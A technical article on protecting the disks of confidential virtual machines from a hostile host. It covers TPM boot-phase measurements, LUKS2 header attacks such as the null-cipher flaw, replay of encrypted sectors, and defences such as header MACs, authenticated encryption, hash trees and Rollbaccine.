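
Once a boot phase marker is measured into the TPM register, nobody can reverse it before the next reboot. If the owner seals the key to the register's value after `enter-initrd`, the initramfs can get the key but no later program can, including one on a substituted disk. systemd-measure calculates the value for a chosen phase in advance. The services that write the markers do nothing unless the guest boots through systemd's UKI stub.

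PCR 7 has no such barrier. Red Hat mentions a proposal to add one between the initramfs and the interactive system. Version 261 of systemd added a marker, `os-separator`, to PCRs 0–7, 9 and 12–14, but systemd writes it when the operating system first detects the TPM, usually near the start of the initramfs. The marker separates the firmware's measurements from the operating system's, but it does not prevent a substituted root filesystem from getting the key.

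The new marker affects policies that expect PCR 12 or PCR 13 to be zero, such as those from AWS's corrected tool. In a guest that uses systemd 261, those registers should be nonzero once the marker is in place, even if the stub recorded nothing. Owners who upgrade have to replace the zero with the value that the marker alone produces.

The remaining defense records which disk the initramfs opened. systemd can extend PCR 15 with a fingerprint of the volume key, which systemd defines as:

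fingerprint = HMAC(volume key, "cryptsetup:" ‖ volume name ‖ disk identifier)

An HMAC is a hash that also takes a secret key as input, so an attacker who copies the volume's name and identifier still can't produce the right fingerprint without the volume key. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the key, so the owner could publish the expected value and let others compare it with a TPM's signed statement. The fingerprint shows which key opened the disk, and it stays the same if the disk's contents change.

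PCR 15 serves three purposes in practice:

- The policy for the root disk can require PCR 15 to be zero. Opening any disk then changes the register, and the TPM won't release the key a second time in that boot.
- A check in the initramfs can compare PCR 15 with the expected value and stop the boot if the wrong disk is open.
- Keys for additional data disks can require the value that PCR 15 has after the right root disk opens. The data disks then stay locked if someone connects them to another guest.

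Requiring a zero is the simplest option, but if the initramfs opens several disks and the attacker has substituted only the last, the others are already open when the attacker's software starts. It also complicates updates in openSUSE. The tool that maintains the policy needs a recovery PIN to change it, and the TPM protects that PIN with the same policy. After boot the policy no longer matches, so the user would have to type the PIN for every update.

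openSUSE therefore chose to stop the boot. Planas describes a service that calculates the expected PCR 15 value and signs it, and another that checks it just before the initramfs switches to the root filesystem. With three encrypted disks there are six possible orders of opening, each with a different final value, so a further service fixes the order.

This works against someone who steals a laptop, but a hostile host could get around it. The initramfs reads the expected value, its signature and the public key from the boot partition, which the host can write to. The host knows the volume key of its own disk, so it can calculate the matching value, sign it with a new key and replace all three. Planas concedes that the signature adds little for this reason. On a confidential VM, the public key or the expected fingerprint must be in a measured file.

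Planas also recommends requiring a PIN in addition to the right PCR values. A substituted system can't get the disk key without the PIN. But a cloud server that has to restart at night, when no one is there to enter the PIN, can't use this defense unless a service sends the PIN and so acts as a key broker.

The developers of IncusOS, a small operating system for running containers and virtual machines, had trouble judging whether oddlama's attack affected them. A user asked them about it in the forum thread *Potential LUKS encryption bypass through filesystem confusion*. The IncusOS disk policy covered PCRs 4, 7 and 11, and the developers first pointed to the phase markers in PCR 11. They then argued that the attack was moot because the encrypted disk held only configuration. All programs came from a `/usr` partition under dm-verity, with its root hash in a signed UKI, and Linux refused to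 run programs from the encrypted disk. They thought an attacker could at most cause a factory reset. They later reported that the attack was a problem, published a vulnerability notice rated high, and released images with a stricter TPM policy.

They didn't say in the thread which part of the argument had failed. A policy on PCR 11 protects against a substituted root only if it requires the value from the initramfs phase. A substituted configuration carries the same risk as an unprotected `/etc`. Owners with a similar design should test the attack on their own image before deciding it doesn't apply.

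### Keys that the processor derives

On SEV-SNP, a guest can unlock its disk without a key service or a TPM. *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, describes how the guest can request a key that the secure processor derives from a root key in the hardware. The guest can use this key for any purpose, including encrypting its disk key. The secure processor derives the same key whenever it gets the same inputs, so the guest doesn't need to store it.

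The inputs to the key request determine which other guests can get the same key. In the kernel patch by Singh, an AMD engineer, the request contains a choice of root key, a selection of facts about the guest, a privilege level, and version numbers for the guest and the platform. AMD's specification lets the guest select its launch measurement as one of these facts, in which case a guest with different boot files gets a different key. If the guest selects nothing specific to itself, other guests on the same machine can derive the same key, as a reviewer pointed out in a discussion with Singh.

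Selecting the launch measurement as an input to the key still doesn't distinguish two guests with the same boot files. In a kernel mailing-list exchange from August 2023, Dionna Glaze quoted a colleague's objection that one virtual machine could read another's stored secrets because the measurement is too general to distinguish their images. If two customers start the same public UKI on one machine, either can derive the key to the other's disk. The host can do the same by starting the UKI with its own disk. A boot-phase marker can't prevent this here, because the launch measurement stays fixed and software on the substituted root gets the same key as the initramfs did.

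Code at VMPL0 can request a key that the guest's operating system, running at a less privileged level, can't obtain. That code then needs a rule for when to release the disk key, which a virtual TPM already provides through its PCR policies.

The root key determines which machines can read the disk. It usually comes from secrets unique to one chip, so moving the guest to another machine makes its disk unreadable. Cloud providers can instead load a key that they obtain from AMD. According to Glaze, this key ties derivation to a provider's whole fleet rather than to a single machine. The disk can then move within the fleet, but a copy of the same UKI can also derive the key on more machines.

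Software updates are harder to handle with a derived key than with a TPM. A new kernel changes the launch measurement, so the updated guest derives a different key and can't open its disk. With a TPM, the old system can calculate the new system's PCR values and seal the disk key to them before it restarts. A guest that relies on a derived key can't calculate the new key in advance, because that requires the hardware's root key and the secure processor uses only the requesting guest's measurement. Firmware and microcode updates can also lock the guest out of its disk, since the chip-specific root key depends on their versions.

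The owner can encrypt a second copy of the volume key with a recovery password kept outside the cloud, and use it after each update. Alternatively, while both guests are running, the old one could check the new one's attestation report and send it the volume key over an encrypted channel. Either way, the guest needs a secret released to it remotely, which derived keys were supposed to make unnecessary. Leaving the measurement out of the key derivation inputs would keep the derived key the same across updates, but would also let software the owner never approved derive it.

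Intel TDX doesn't currently have an equivalent. COCOON's *Persistent Key Derivation (Seal Protocol)* states that TDX 1.5 has no sealing function and that one is expected in TDX 2.0. In the meantime, COCOON runs a helper program on the host inside an SGX enclave. SGX is an older Intel technology that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. The TDX guest attests to the enclave, which then derives a key for it. *Loose SEAL*, a proposal for keeping a TDX application's data across crashes and restarts, uses an SGX helper for the same reason.

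COCOON's keys stay the same across restarts but depend on the guest's image and configuration, so a host that changes either one gets a different key. Updating the image also changes the key, so the owner has to migrate the data in the same way as on SEV-SNP.

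## When the host chooses the key or the cipher

Guest software often treats opening an encrypted disk without an error as proof that the guest encrypted it. Constellation did so until October 2025. It treated a volume as confidential once the disk key had opened it, according to *CVE-2025-58356* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability list of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. Contrast, another Edgeless Systems product, which runs containers in confidential VMs, made the same assumption. Corgea's *Contrast has insecure LUKS2 persistent storage partitions may be opened and used* explains that Contrast's startup program checked whether a disk was already in cryptsetup's format. If it was, the program took this to mean that the guest had encrypted the disk on an earlier run and then restarted.

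Unlocking the disk shows only that it accepts the guest's key. The host supplies the disk, so it can encrypt the volume itself and keep the volume key, or edit the disk's header so that the guest writes its data unencrypted. The launch measurement stays correct in both cases.

### A volume prepared in advance

A TPM has a storage root key, which is a pair of keys. The private key never leaves the TPM. Anyone with the public key can encrypt a secret that only this TPM can decrypt, so an owner can prepare a disk for a guest that hasn't started yet. The public key isn't secret, however, and the host can do the same. Red Hat describes the attack:

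1. The host starts its own operating system on the customer's virtual machine and reads the public key from the virtual TPM.
2. It takes the guest's operating system image, which may be publicly available, encrypts it and records the volume key.
3. It seals the key that unlocks the disk to the guest's TPM.
4. It starts the guest with this disk.

For a public image, the host can calculate the PCR values of a genuine boot as easily as the owner, and seal a key it already has to them. The TPM then releases the key, the disk opens, and the host can decrypt whatever the guest writes to it. This differs from filesystem confusion, which targets the key to a disk that already holds the victim's data.

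A guest could instead start from an unencrypted image and encrypt it on first boot with a random volume key. This doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the guest must first detect that it is booting for the first time. Its protected memory is empty at every start, so it has to check the disk. If the host supplies a prepared volume at the first boot, a guest with Contrast's logic accepts it as its own and never generates a key.

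The guest could use a fresh key to re-encrypt any volume it receives, but Red Hat points out that the host could have added a backdoor to the image before encrypting it. The backdoor would then run inside the guest, where it could read the new volume key and send it out. If the programs come from a dm-verity disk with a measured root hash, the host can't add a backdoor to them. The writable volume could still contain configuration that the host wrote.

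### Evidence of where a volume was encrypted

The guest, or whoever verifies it, therefore needs evidence of who created the volume key. Red Hat proposes different evidence depending on where the encryption happens.

If a trusted environment encrypts the disk before the guest first starts, it can sign a statement containing a value derived from the volume key, along with facts about the source image and itself. The statement can be stored in the LUKS2 header or on the boot partition, because the host can't forge the signature. After opening the disk, the initramfs would derive the same value from the volume key it obtained and check the signature. A volume prepared by the host would fail this check, provided that the public key is in a measured file. *Full disk encryption for Confidential Computing guests* (Esposito and Kuznetsov, 2026) adds that the environment has to encrypt each guest's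 volume individually. Otherwise, anyone with one copy of the image and its volume key could decrypt the others.

If the guest encrypts its own disk, it must also produce the evidence. Red Hat wants this evidence to prove that the key was created in a confidential VM and that nobody, not even the VM's owner, could interact with the VM at the time. Someone who could run commands in the VM at that point could choose or copy the volume key, and the hardware would still correctly report a genuine confidential VM. An initramfs without a shell or a password prompt prevents such interaction. It could, for example, have the TPM sign the PCR 11 value at that stage together with a hash of the new volume key. A verifier could then tell that the key existed before the initramfs finished and which boot files had created it.

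No finished version of this record seems to exist. Red Hat's engineers proposed it in systemd issue 40410 for systemd-repart, the tool that creates and encrypts partitions during boot. Esposito and Kuznetsov presented it as a proposal at the FOSDEM conference in 2026, and Red Hat's article still described it as one in May. systemd's list of its own TPM measurements includes the keyslot that opened the disk and whether a TPM or some other method supplied the key, but not the environment in which the volume was encrypted. The keyslot entry doesn't reveal that the host prepared a volume, because the guest's own TPM opens such a volume too.

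systemd does have a simpler defense for disks encrypted in advance. Poettering, posting as pid_eins (2026), announced that version 260 has an option called `fixate-volume-key=`, which takes a hash derived from the volume key. If the disk's volume key doesn't match the hash, systemd refuses to open the disk. systemd-repart can write the option into the guest's disk configuration when it creates an image. According to pid_eins, the aim is to make it hard to swap a properly protected disk for one with much weaker protection.

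In a confidential VM, the option has to be in a measured file or on the measured command line, so the owner has to know the volume key before calculating the expected measurement. The option therefore suits a disk that the owner encrypts, but not one that the guest encrypts on its first boot.

### What the LUKS2 header controls

The problem with the TPM's public key doesn't arise when the owner sends the disk key over the network, as in SNPGuard. The host never learns the disk key, so it can't use that key to encrypt a volume key of its own. But the host can still change the header that specifies how cryptsetup uses the disk key.

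A LUKS2 disk starts with this header, and the encrypted data follows. Trail of Bits describes two identical copies of the settings, each with a binary part and a part in JSON, a common text format, followed by the keyslots. The main parts are:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Keyslot data | Copies of the volume key, each encrypted under a passphrase or token |
| Keyslot settings | The cipher for each copy, and the function that turns the passphrase into a key |
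| Segment settings | The cipher for the disk's data |
| Digest | A hash of the volume key |
| Tokens | Other material for unlocking the disk, such as a key sealed to a TPM |

To open the disk, cryptsetup reads the settings and derives a key from the passphrase, normally with Argon2id. It decrypts a keyslot with that key to get a volume key, then hashes the volume key and compares the result with the digest to check whether the passphrase was right. If the two match, it sets up dm-crypt with the volume key and the cipher listed for the data.

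The digest detects a wrong passphrase but not a hostile header, because the host can choose a volume key, compute its digest and write both. The digest also doesn't cover the names of the ciphers. According to the release notes for cryptsetup 2.4.3, from 2022, LUKS2 protects its visible settings only against random changes, not deliberate ones.

According to systemd's *crypttab* manual, an administrator can specify a cipher, a hash function and a key size in the file that lists a system's encrypted disks, but systemd ignores all three for a LUKS disk because the disk's header provides them. Even if the owner writes AES into a measured configuration file, the guest will still use whatever cipher the host put in the header.

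### A cipher that does nothing

Cryptsetup accepts a cipher called `cipher_null-ecb`, which ignores its key and returns the data unchanged. According to the release notes for cryptsetup 2.8.1, people sometimes use it to create an empty, unencrypted container that they encrypt later. A host can put the null cipher in two places.

Setting the keyslot cipher to null makes the disk open with any passphrase. The host writes a volume key of its choice into the keyslot, unencrypted, along with the matching digest. When the guest tries its passphrase, the null cipher returns the host's volume key, the digest matches, and cryptsetup reports success. The host needs no information about the guest's keys. It can also set the data cipher to null, or leave it as AES, since the host can decrypt data encrypted with the volume key it chose.

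If the host sets the null cipher in the segment settings, the keyslot stays intact. The guest still needs its real passphrase and gets the real volume key, but then writes to the disk without encryption. The host needs the header of a disk that the guest formatted with the same passphrase. This is easy to get, because the host stores the guest's disks and can copy the header of any volume the guest has used. systemd's `fixate-volume-key=` probably won't detect the change, because the volume key is correct.

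Neither change decrypts what the guest wrote earlier under AES. Those blocks look like random bytes when read through the null cipher, so the host has to put a new filesystem on the disk before the guest can mount it. A person would notice that their files had vanished, but an automated guest that expects a new or nearly empty volume may carry on and write its secrets there. The host can also control what the guest reads by filling the new filesystem with its own files.

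### The October 2025 disclosure

Trail of Bits found the flaw on 8 October 2025 during a security review, then notified the affected projects and cryptsetup's maintainers, and published its findings on 30 October. It counted eight affected confidential computing systems. These systems are typically used for private AI inference, private blockchains and joint analysis of several parties' data, and don't normally have users who log in. Trail of Bits found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw.

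INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59054* (2025) describes the consequences for dstack. If the host supplied a crafted data volume, the guest opened it, mounted it at `/data` and wrote its secrets there, including the keys for WireGuard, a program that encrypts network connections. The host could also place data on the volume in advance, which might let it take control of programs in the guest. Version 0.5.4 fixed the flaw. INCIBE dates the entry 12 September 2025, almost four weeks before the first date in Trail of Bits' timeline, and neither source explains the difference.

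Constellation fixed the same flaw in version 2.24.0. INCIBE rates it 8.3 out of 10 (high), while GitLab's *CVE-2025-58356* (2025) uses an older version of the scoring system and rates it 6 (medium). GitLab's score takes into account that the attacker needs high privileges on the machine, which is a good reason to rate a flaw lower in most software. The higher score is a better guide here because a confidential VM is supposed to withstand an attacker who already has those privileges.

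### What cryptsetup fixed and what it left

cryptsetup 2.8.1, released on 19 October 2025, no longer opens a LUKS2 disk through a keyslot with a null cipher unless the passphrase is empty. A guest with a real passphrase therefore rejects a disk that would accept any passphrase.

The older LUKS1 format already had this rule. According to the release notes for cryptsetup 1.6.8, the maintainers added it after a 2015 security bulletin from Qubes OS, a desktop system built on virtual machines. An attacker could have connected a second disk with the real disk's identifier and a faked header that specified the null cipher, and the user would have started a different system without noticing. The attack on confidential VMs uses the same trick on the newer LUKS2 format.

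Version 2.8.1 still accepts a null cipher for the data. The maintainers told Trail of Bits that LUKS isn't intended to provide integrity against such an attacker, and that null ciphers matter for compatibility with older disks. This agrees with the 2015 notes, which say that LUKS provides only confidentiality and that a properly configured system should have separate integrity protection. But the notes for version 2.4.3 say that a deliberate change to the header "must not cause a violation of data confidentiality", and a header that makes the guest write its secrets unencrypted does cause one. The maintainers' reply is reasonable for a stolen laptop, because the thief doesn't normally return it for further use, but it leaves developers of confidential VMs to check the header themselves.

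An earlier flaw, CVE-2021-4122, shows that checking for null ciphers alone wouldn't be enough. LUKS2 can re-encrypt a disk while it is in use, and it records its progress in the header so that it can continue after a crash. An attacker could edit the header to make it look as if a crash had interrupted decryption. The next time someone opened the disk with the correct passphrase, cryptsetup would permanently decrypt part of it without a visible warning. The attacker could then change the exposed data and fake an interrupted encryption, so that cryptsetup would encrypt the data again.

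Trail of Bits writes that the flaw could decrypt the whole disk. cryptsetup's notes give a maximum of just over 3 GiB with the default settings, which covers the whole disk only if the volume is small. On a laptop, the attack required repeated physical access, but a host always has that kind of access to its guests' disks. Versions 2.4.3 and 2.3.7, announced in January 2022, fixed the flaw (Openwall, 2022). They protect the re-encryption settings, but not the ordinary cipher settings, with a digest that requires a valid passphrase to compute.

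### Copying the header before checking it

The guest has to copy the header into its protected memory before checking it, as with the kernel in measured direct boot. Otherwise the host could return the genuine header to the script that checks it and an altered one to cryptsetup.

cryptsetup can avoid this with a detached header, one that it reads from a separate file. Trail of Bits recommends these steps:

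1. Copy the header to a file on a tmpfs, a filesystem in the guest's memory.
2. Check the copy.
3. Open the disk with the `--header` option, which makes cryptsetup use the copy and ignore the header on the disk.

systemd's disk configuration has a `header=` option for the same purpose. The file must really be in memory, however. On a guest whose `/tmp` directory is on an ordinary disk, the copy would go straight back to storage that the host controls.

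### Three ways to check it

Trail of Bits prefers a message authentication code (MAC), a checksum that nobody can compute without a secret key. The guest computes the MAC over the entire header when it formats the disk, and checks it at every later boot. Any change to the header fails the check, even one that the developers hadn't thought of. The guest needs a MAC key that the host doesn't have, and could derive one from the secret that unlocks the disk. It also has to reject a disk that has no MAC, since the host could otherwise delete the MAC and edit the header. The check still passes if the host restores an old header with its old MAC, so the host could bring back a passphrase that the owner had since removed.

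The guest can also check the settings one by one. This works for existing disks, which don't have a MAC. Trail of Bits' example script requires exactly one ordinary keyslot, encrypted with AES-XTS and unlocked through Argon2id. It also requires a single data segment encrypted with AES-XTS, and allows no special flags or tokens. The limit of one keyslot also helps against a faked re-encryption, because cryptsetup stores re-encryption progress in a separate keyslot. Owners who seal their keys to a TPM would have to adapt the script, since systemd normally stores the sealed key as a token in the header.

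A field-by-field check misses unsafe values in any field it doesn't cover, so Contrast's check has to keep up with every feature that cryptsetup adds to the LUKS header. Contrast's developers describe the interpretation of these headers as a large attack surface, and mention automatic re-encryption and weak ciphers as remaining risks.

The last possibility is to measure the header. Before requesting the disk key, the initramfs would remove the random salts and digests, which differ from disk to disk, and either record the remaining settings in a TPM register or include them in the evidence for the key service. A verifier could then check the settings against a policy that can change without a new guest image. However, the key service has to be given the expected value and enforce it, and the host could still use any volume with the approved settings.

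| Repair | Main advantage | Main drawback | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAC over the header | Detects every change | Doesn't work on existing disks without a MAC | Flashbots tdx-init, Fortanix Salmiac |
| Checking the fields | Works on existing disks | Detects only what the developers thought of | Constellation, Oasis ROFL, dstack, Cosmian VM, Secret Network |
| Measuring the header | The verifier decides what to accept | The key service has to enforce it | None of the patched projects |

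Contrast also checks a copy of the header in memory before opening the disk. Confidential Containers told Trail of Bits that its persistent storage was still in development and that it would take the findings into account. Most projects chose the repair that Trail of Bits ranks second, probably because their customers already had disks in use.

These repairs don't necessarily detect a volume that the host encrypted with ordinary settings and whose key it sealed to the guest's TPM. The header lists only proper ciphers, so it passes field checks and produces an acceptable measurement. A MAC helps only if its key comes from somewhere other than the disk. If the guest derives the MAC key from the sealed secret, the host has that key too, because the host sealed the secret.

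Some guests could do without the header. systemd's manual describes a plain mode of dm-crypt, in which the guest's configuration sets the cipher and the disk has no keyslots. If that configuration is measured and the key comes from the owner, the host has no settings to edit. But the owner can't add a recovery passphrase and must re-encrypt the disk to change the key.

### Rejecting guests without the fix

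Installing a fixed release doesn't protect the owner while verifiers still accept the old one. The host chooses which boot files to start, so it can start an old Constellation image with a crafted disk. The attestation report will be valid and contain the measurement that verifiers accepted before the fix. The measurement doesn't cover the encrypted disk, so the report doesn't show that the disk's header was altered. If a key service or a user accepts the report, the guest receives secrets and may write them where the host can read them.

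Trail of Bits therefore advises anyone who checks attestation reports to reject versions from before the fix. With an allow-list, the owner deletes the measurements of Constellation releases before 2.24.0 or dstack releases before 0.5.4. With signed images, the owner raises the minimum version number or replaces the certificate. For Contrast, the minimum should be 1.13.0, because version 1.12.1 included cryptsetup 2.8.1, which blocked the null cipher in keyslots, but didn't yet check the rest of the header.

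## Altered and replayed blocks on writable disks

A guest with the right key and a sound header still reads its encrypted data from the host. dm-verity would catch any change to that data, but it works only on read-only disks. Linux normally protects a writable disk with encryption alone, and its standard encryption does not check that the data is genuine or current.

### What AES-XTS leaves open

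By default, cryptsetup encrypts disks with AES-XTS. AES encrypts units of exactly 16 bytes, and XTS is a method of applying it to a whole disk. dm-crypt divides a 512-byte sector into 32 units and encrypts each one like this:

T = AES(K₂, n) · αʲ

C = AES(K₁, P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

P is a 16-byte unit of data and C is its ciphertext. n is the sector number, and j is the unit's position in the sector, from 0 to 31. K₁ and K₂ are the two halves of the volume key, α is a fixed constant, and ⊕ is bitwise XOR. T depends on n and j, so the same data encrypts differently at different locations.

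XTS ciphertext is exactly as long as the data, which leaves no room for a check value. The formula also contains nothing that changes over time, so writing the same 16 bytes to the same place again gives the same ciphertext. The US standards institute NIST recommends XTS only for secrecy, in "The XTS-AES Mode for Confidentiality on Storage Devices", which *XTS mode revisited* (2025) cites.

If the host changes any bit in a 16-byte unit of ciphertext, the guest decrypts the whole unit to random-looking data and gets no error. The other units in the sector stay intact. The host can't choose the result, but a random change is sometimes enough. Suppose a program treats a user as an ordinary user if a certain byte is zero and as an administrator otherwise. After scrambling, that byte is nonzero 255 times out of 256, which makes the user an administrator if the program tolerates random-looking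 data in the other 15 bytes.

The host has more control when it restores old data. Red Hat points out that the host can put back a single 16-byte unit it copied earlier, and the unit will decrypt to exactly what the guest once wrote there. The host can also mix old and new units to assemble a sector that the guest never wrote.

The host can find the right unit by comparing copies of the disk to see what changed after each event. dm-crypt keeps the data in its original order, so a host with another guest from the same public image can guess which file a sector belongs to. Red Hat adds that researchers need to study how well XTS withstands an attacker who collects many versions of the same sector.

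*ROLLBACCINE* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the harm this can do to a server. A program stores the number of password attempts in a file and blocks the account after ten. The host can make ten guesses, restore the old counter and restart the guest. The host has to restart the guest because a running guest would probably read the counter from its page cache. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so 999 restarts are enough to try them all, which takes less than 17 hours at one minute per restart. A key service that automatically releases the disk key would help the host at every restart, but its log would also show a thousand releases in one day.

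### A check value for every sector

Authenticated encryption adds a tag to each sector, a check value that nobody can compute without the key. *Practical Cryptographic Data Integrity Protection with Full Disk Encryption Extended Version* (2018) describes how Linux does this. dm-crypt encrypts the sector and computes the tag, and dm-integrity, the layer below it, stores the tag on the disk:

tag = MAC(key, sector number ‖ random value ‖ ciphertext)

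If the host alters the ciphertext or moves it to another sector, the tag no longer matches and the read fails with an I/O error. dm-crypt picks a new random value for each write, so the same data gives different ciphertext every time. The host can still see which sectors the guest writes.

The tag has to depend on a secret key. dm-integrity can also store ordinary checksums such as CRC-32, which detect errors from faulty hardware but don't detect tampering by the host, because the host can compute a new checksum for the altered data.

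With the common cipher AES-GCM, each sector needs a 16-byte tag and a 12-byte random value, which together equal 0.7% of a 4,096-byte sector but 5.5% of a 512-byte one. dm-integrity stores this information in separate areas between stretches of data, so each write has to change two places on the disk. A crash between the two changes would leave a sector whose tag doesn't match. To avoid this, dm-integrity writes both the data and the tag to a journal before copying them to their final locations, which means that everything is written to the disk twice.

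Sommer, Misono and colleagues (2026), in *CVM-Store*, measured how fast a guest could read from a fast NVMe drive with different kinds of encryption:

| Encryption | Ordinary VM | Confidential VM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.41 GB/s | 6.56 GB/s |
| AES-XTS | 10.33 GB/s | 4.10 GB/s |
| AES-XTS with SHA-256 tags | 5.94 GB/s | 4.11 GB/s |
| AEGIS-128 | 8.14 GB/s | 5.07 GB/s |

In the confidential VM, adding tags to AES-XTS didn't slow reads. Copying data between shared and private memory had already halved the speed of the unencrypted disk. AEGIS-128, a newer cipher that encrypts and authenticates in one operation, was faster than AES-XTS without tags.

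Integrity protection slows writes more than reads. In *Securing Filesystems for Confidential Computing*, Giantsidi, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026) tested dm-integrity under the ext4 filesystem on Azure's network disks. With 4 KB blocks, write throughput fell by a factor of 1.5 to 5, and random reads were 1.7 times slower. With 1 MB blocks, writes were still 2.3 times slower. PostgreSQL transactions were 1.2 times slower on a database of about 1 GB and 1.9 times slower on one of about 10 GB.

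Chu and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no slowdown for PostgreSQL with dm-crypt and dm-integrity. They used a local disk and tested only the smaller database size, at which transactions waited longer for each other than for the disk. With a larger database or a network disk, performance is likely to be closer to the slower figures. Setup also takes time, and formatting the 600 GB test disk took about ten minutes.

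Linux has supported authenticated disk encryption since cryptsetup 2.0.0, but Cryptsetup's *v2.8.0 ReleaseNotes* call it "still an experimental feature". According to Red Hat, it was still experimental in May 2026, and distributions didn't use it by default. systemd is also adding it slowly. Esposito and Kuznetsov announced experimental support in systemd-repart for version 260.

Cryptsetup 2.8.0 also introduced an inline mode for drives that can store a tag next to each sector. This mode makes dm-integrity and its journal unnecessary. As Cryptsetup describes it, it only improves performance, so the tags give the same protection as before. The mode had some early problems, including one with the detached headers that Trail of Bits recommends; version 2.8.2 fixed that one.

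### Why an old sector still passes

Tags don't prevent replay. With the password counter, the attack works like this:

1. The guest writes a sector in which the counter is 3. The host copies the ciphertext, the random value and the tag.
2. Someone enters a wrong password, and the guest writes the sector again with the counter at 4 and a new tag.
3. The host puts back everything it copied in step 1. When the guest next reads the sector from the disk, it computes the tag, finds that it matches, and accepts 3 as the current count.

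Both versions of the sector are genuine, and the tag doesn't show which is newer. A version number in each sector wouldn't help by itself, because the host would restore the old number too. The guest would have to store the latest number for every sector somewhere the host can't change it.

Authenticated encryption makes replay attacks less precise, because the host has to restore a whole sector instead of a 16-byte unit. The host can still combine old sectors with new ones or restore the entire disk to an earlier state.

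### Keeping the current root

With a hash tree, the guest only has to keep a single hash, the root, in protected memory. The idea is the same as in dm-verity, except that the root changes with every write. When the guest writes a block, it recomputes the block's hash and every hash above it, up to the root. If the host later restores an old block, the block's hash doesn't match the tree, and if the host also restores the old parts of the tree, they don't match the current root.

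Every write now requires several hashes. The guest also has to verify the neighboring hashes before it uses them, since it would otherwise build the host's changes into the new root. The best shape for the tree depends on how the guest uses the disk. For a 1 TiB disk with 4 KB blocks:

| Hashes combined at each step | Levels | Data hashed per update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 1,792 bytes |
| 128, as in dm-verity | 4 | 16,384 bytes |

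A wide tree is shallow and suits a disk that the guest only reads. A narrow tree needs less hashing for each write, but the guest has to find and update more separate entries. *SGX-LKL* (2019) mentions dm-x, an earlier Linux layer that protected a writable volume against replay. The dm-x layer used a wide tree, which later research found slow on large disks.

While the guest is running, the root in memory is enough to detect replay, but it is lost at shutdown. The guest could encrypt the root and save it on the disk, but the host could then restore an old copy of the disk, including the old root. Chu and colleagues point out that a guest that restarts after such an attack can't distinguish it from an ordinary crash. The host doesn't have to wait for a shutdown, because it can crash the guest at any time.

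A counter that only goes up would solve this. The guest would save the counter's value with the root and compare the two at the next start. According to Sommer and colleagues, confidential VMs have no such counter. Intel's older SGX technology had one, but each increment took 60 to 250 milliseconds and the counter could wear out within days. A virtual TPM can provide counters, but if its state is in a file on the host, the host may be able to restore an old copy of that too. Something outside the host's control therefore has to keep a record of the current state.

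### Faster trees with delayed updates

Burke, Sheatsley and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Storage Integrity in Adversarial Settings*, tried to speed up writes to a hash tree. They started from the Dynamic Merkle Tree, described in *On Scalable Integrity Checking for Secure Cloud Disks* (2024), which rearranges itself during use so that frequently used blocks are closer to the root and need fewer hashes. The Dynamic Merkle Tree still reached only about 200 MB/s in a write-heavy test, 67% less than authenticated encryption without a tree.

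Checking a block took about 2 microseconds, because the guest had usually verified the necessary hashes already and kept them in memory. Updating the tree after a write took a median of 25 microseconds. The new system, PAC, therefore checks every read immediately but delays the updates:

1. When a program writes a block, PAC encrypts it, sends it to the disk, and puts its new tag in a queue in protected memory. The program can continue.
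2. A background thread takes tags from the queue and updates the tree. If the program has overwritten the same block in the meantime, PAC updates the tree only for the latest version.
3. When a program reads a block that is still in the queue, PAC checks it against the queued tag. It checks other blocks against the tree.
4. When a program calls fsync, which asks the system to make its writes permanent, PAC finishes all queued updates and saves the new root before it returns.

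Some earlier systems delayed the checks on reads too, whereas PAC never returns unverified data. Burke and colleagues found that delaying read checks was much faster only in batches of at least 100,000 blocks. Programs then worked with unverified data for 0.8 seconds on average, long enough for a server to send a user a wrong answer.

In the main test, PAC reached about 500 MB/s on a 1 TB disk, which was 2.5 times the speed of the Dynamic Merkle Tree alone and more than 85% of the speed of authenticated encryption without a tree. With larger writes of 256 KB, it was 5.5 times as fast as the tree alone. It gave no advantage when programs mostly read, and little or none when they called fsync more than once per 100 writes.

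The workload favored PAC. In the test, 99% of requests were writes, and their locations followed a Zipf distribution, in which a few places get most of the traffic. With the exponent of 2.5 that Burke and colleagues used, a single location gets about three quarters of all requests:

1 / (1 + 1/2²·⁵ + 1/3²·⁵ + …) ≈ 0.75

PAC can skip most of the updates for that location. Reducing the exponent to 1.5, which spreads the writes more evenly, cut the advantage to a factor of two. The tests used only artificial workloads, on a processor from a generation before SEV-SNP, so the results don't include the overhead of disk access in a confidential VM.

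PAC also doesn't solve the problem of shutdown. Burke and colleagues assume that a tamper-proof counter protects the saved root, and they simulated the counter with a 5-millisecond pause at each fsync. After a crash, PAC rejects stale data but can't always recover the current data, and they leave recovery to future work.

### A second machine that remembers

Rollbaccine, a system by Chu and colleagues, stores the current state on other machines. Like dm-crypt, it is a Linux device mapper that sits between the filesystem and the disk, so programs don't need changes. The guest runs as the primary, with one or more backups that are also confidential VMs. With f backups, the data can survive the failure of any f of the machines.

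The primary encrypts each block it writes, keeps a hash of it in protected memory, and sends the block to the backups. It normally doesn't wait for a reply, because an ordinary disk can also lose recent writes in a crash, and programs that need their writes to survive one already call fsync. When a program calls fsync, Rollbaccine waits until the backups confirm that they have received every write up to then. The primary reads from its own disk and checks each block against the hash in memory.

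After a crash, the primary gets the hashes from the most up-to-date surviving machine, checks its entire disk and replaces any blocks that don't match. It therefore repairs a rolled-back disk the same way as a damaged one. This is stronger than detection alone, which would leave the owner with a disk that the guest won't open.

The host might also start a second copy of the primary while the first is still running, and send some users to each. Rollbaccine prevents this by requiring a restarted machine to join under a new identity and having the other machines stop accepting the old one. A separate service called CCF, which also runs in confidential VMs, keeps the list of current members. Rollbaccine needs CCF only during recovery.

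Chu and colleagues tested Rollbaccine with one backup on SEV-SNP machines in Azure, and compared it with an unprotected local disk:

| Workload | Effect of Rollbaccine |
|---|---|
| PostgreSQL transactions | 15% lower throughput, 19% higher latency |
| File operations in HDFS, a distributed filesystem | At most 5% lower throughput |
| Web server | About the same |
| Varmail, a simulated mail server | 71% lower throughput, 2.7 times the latency |

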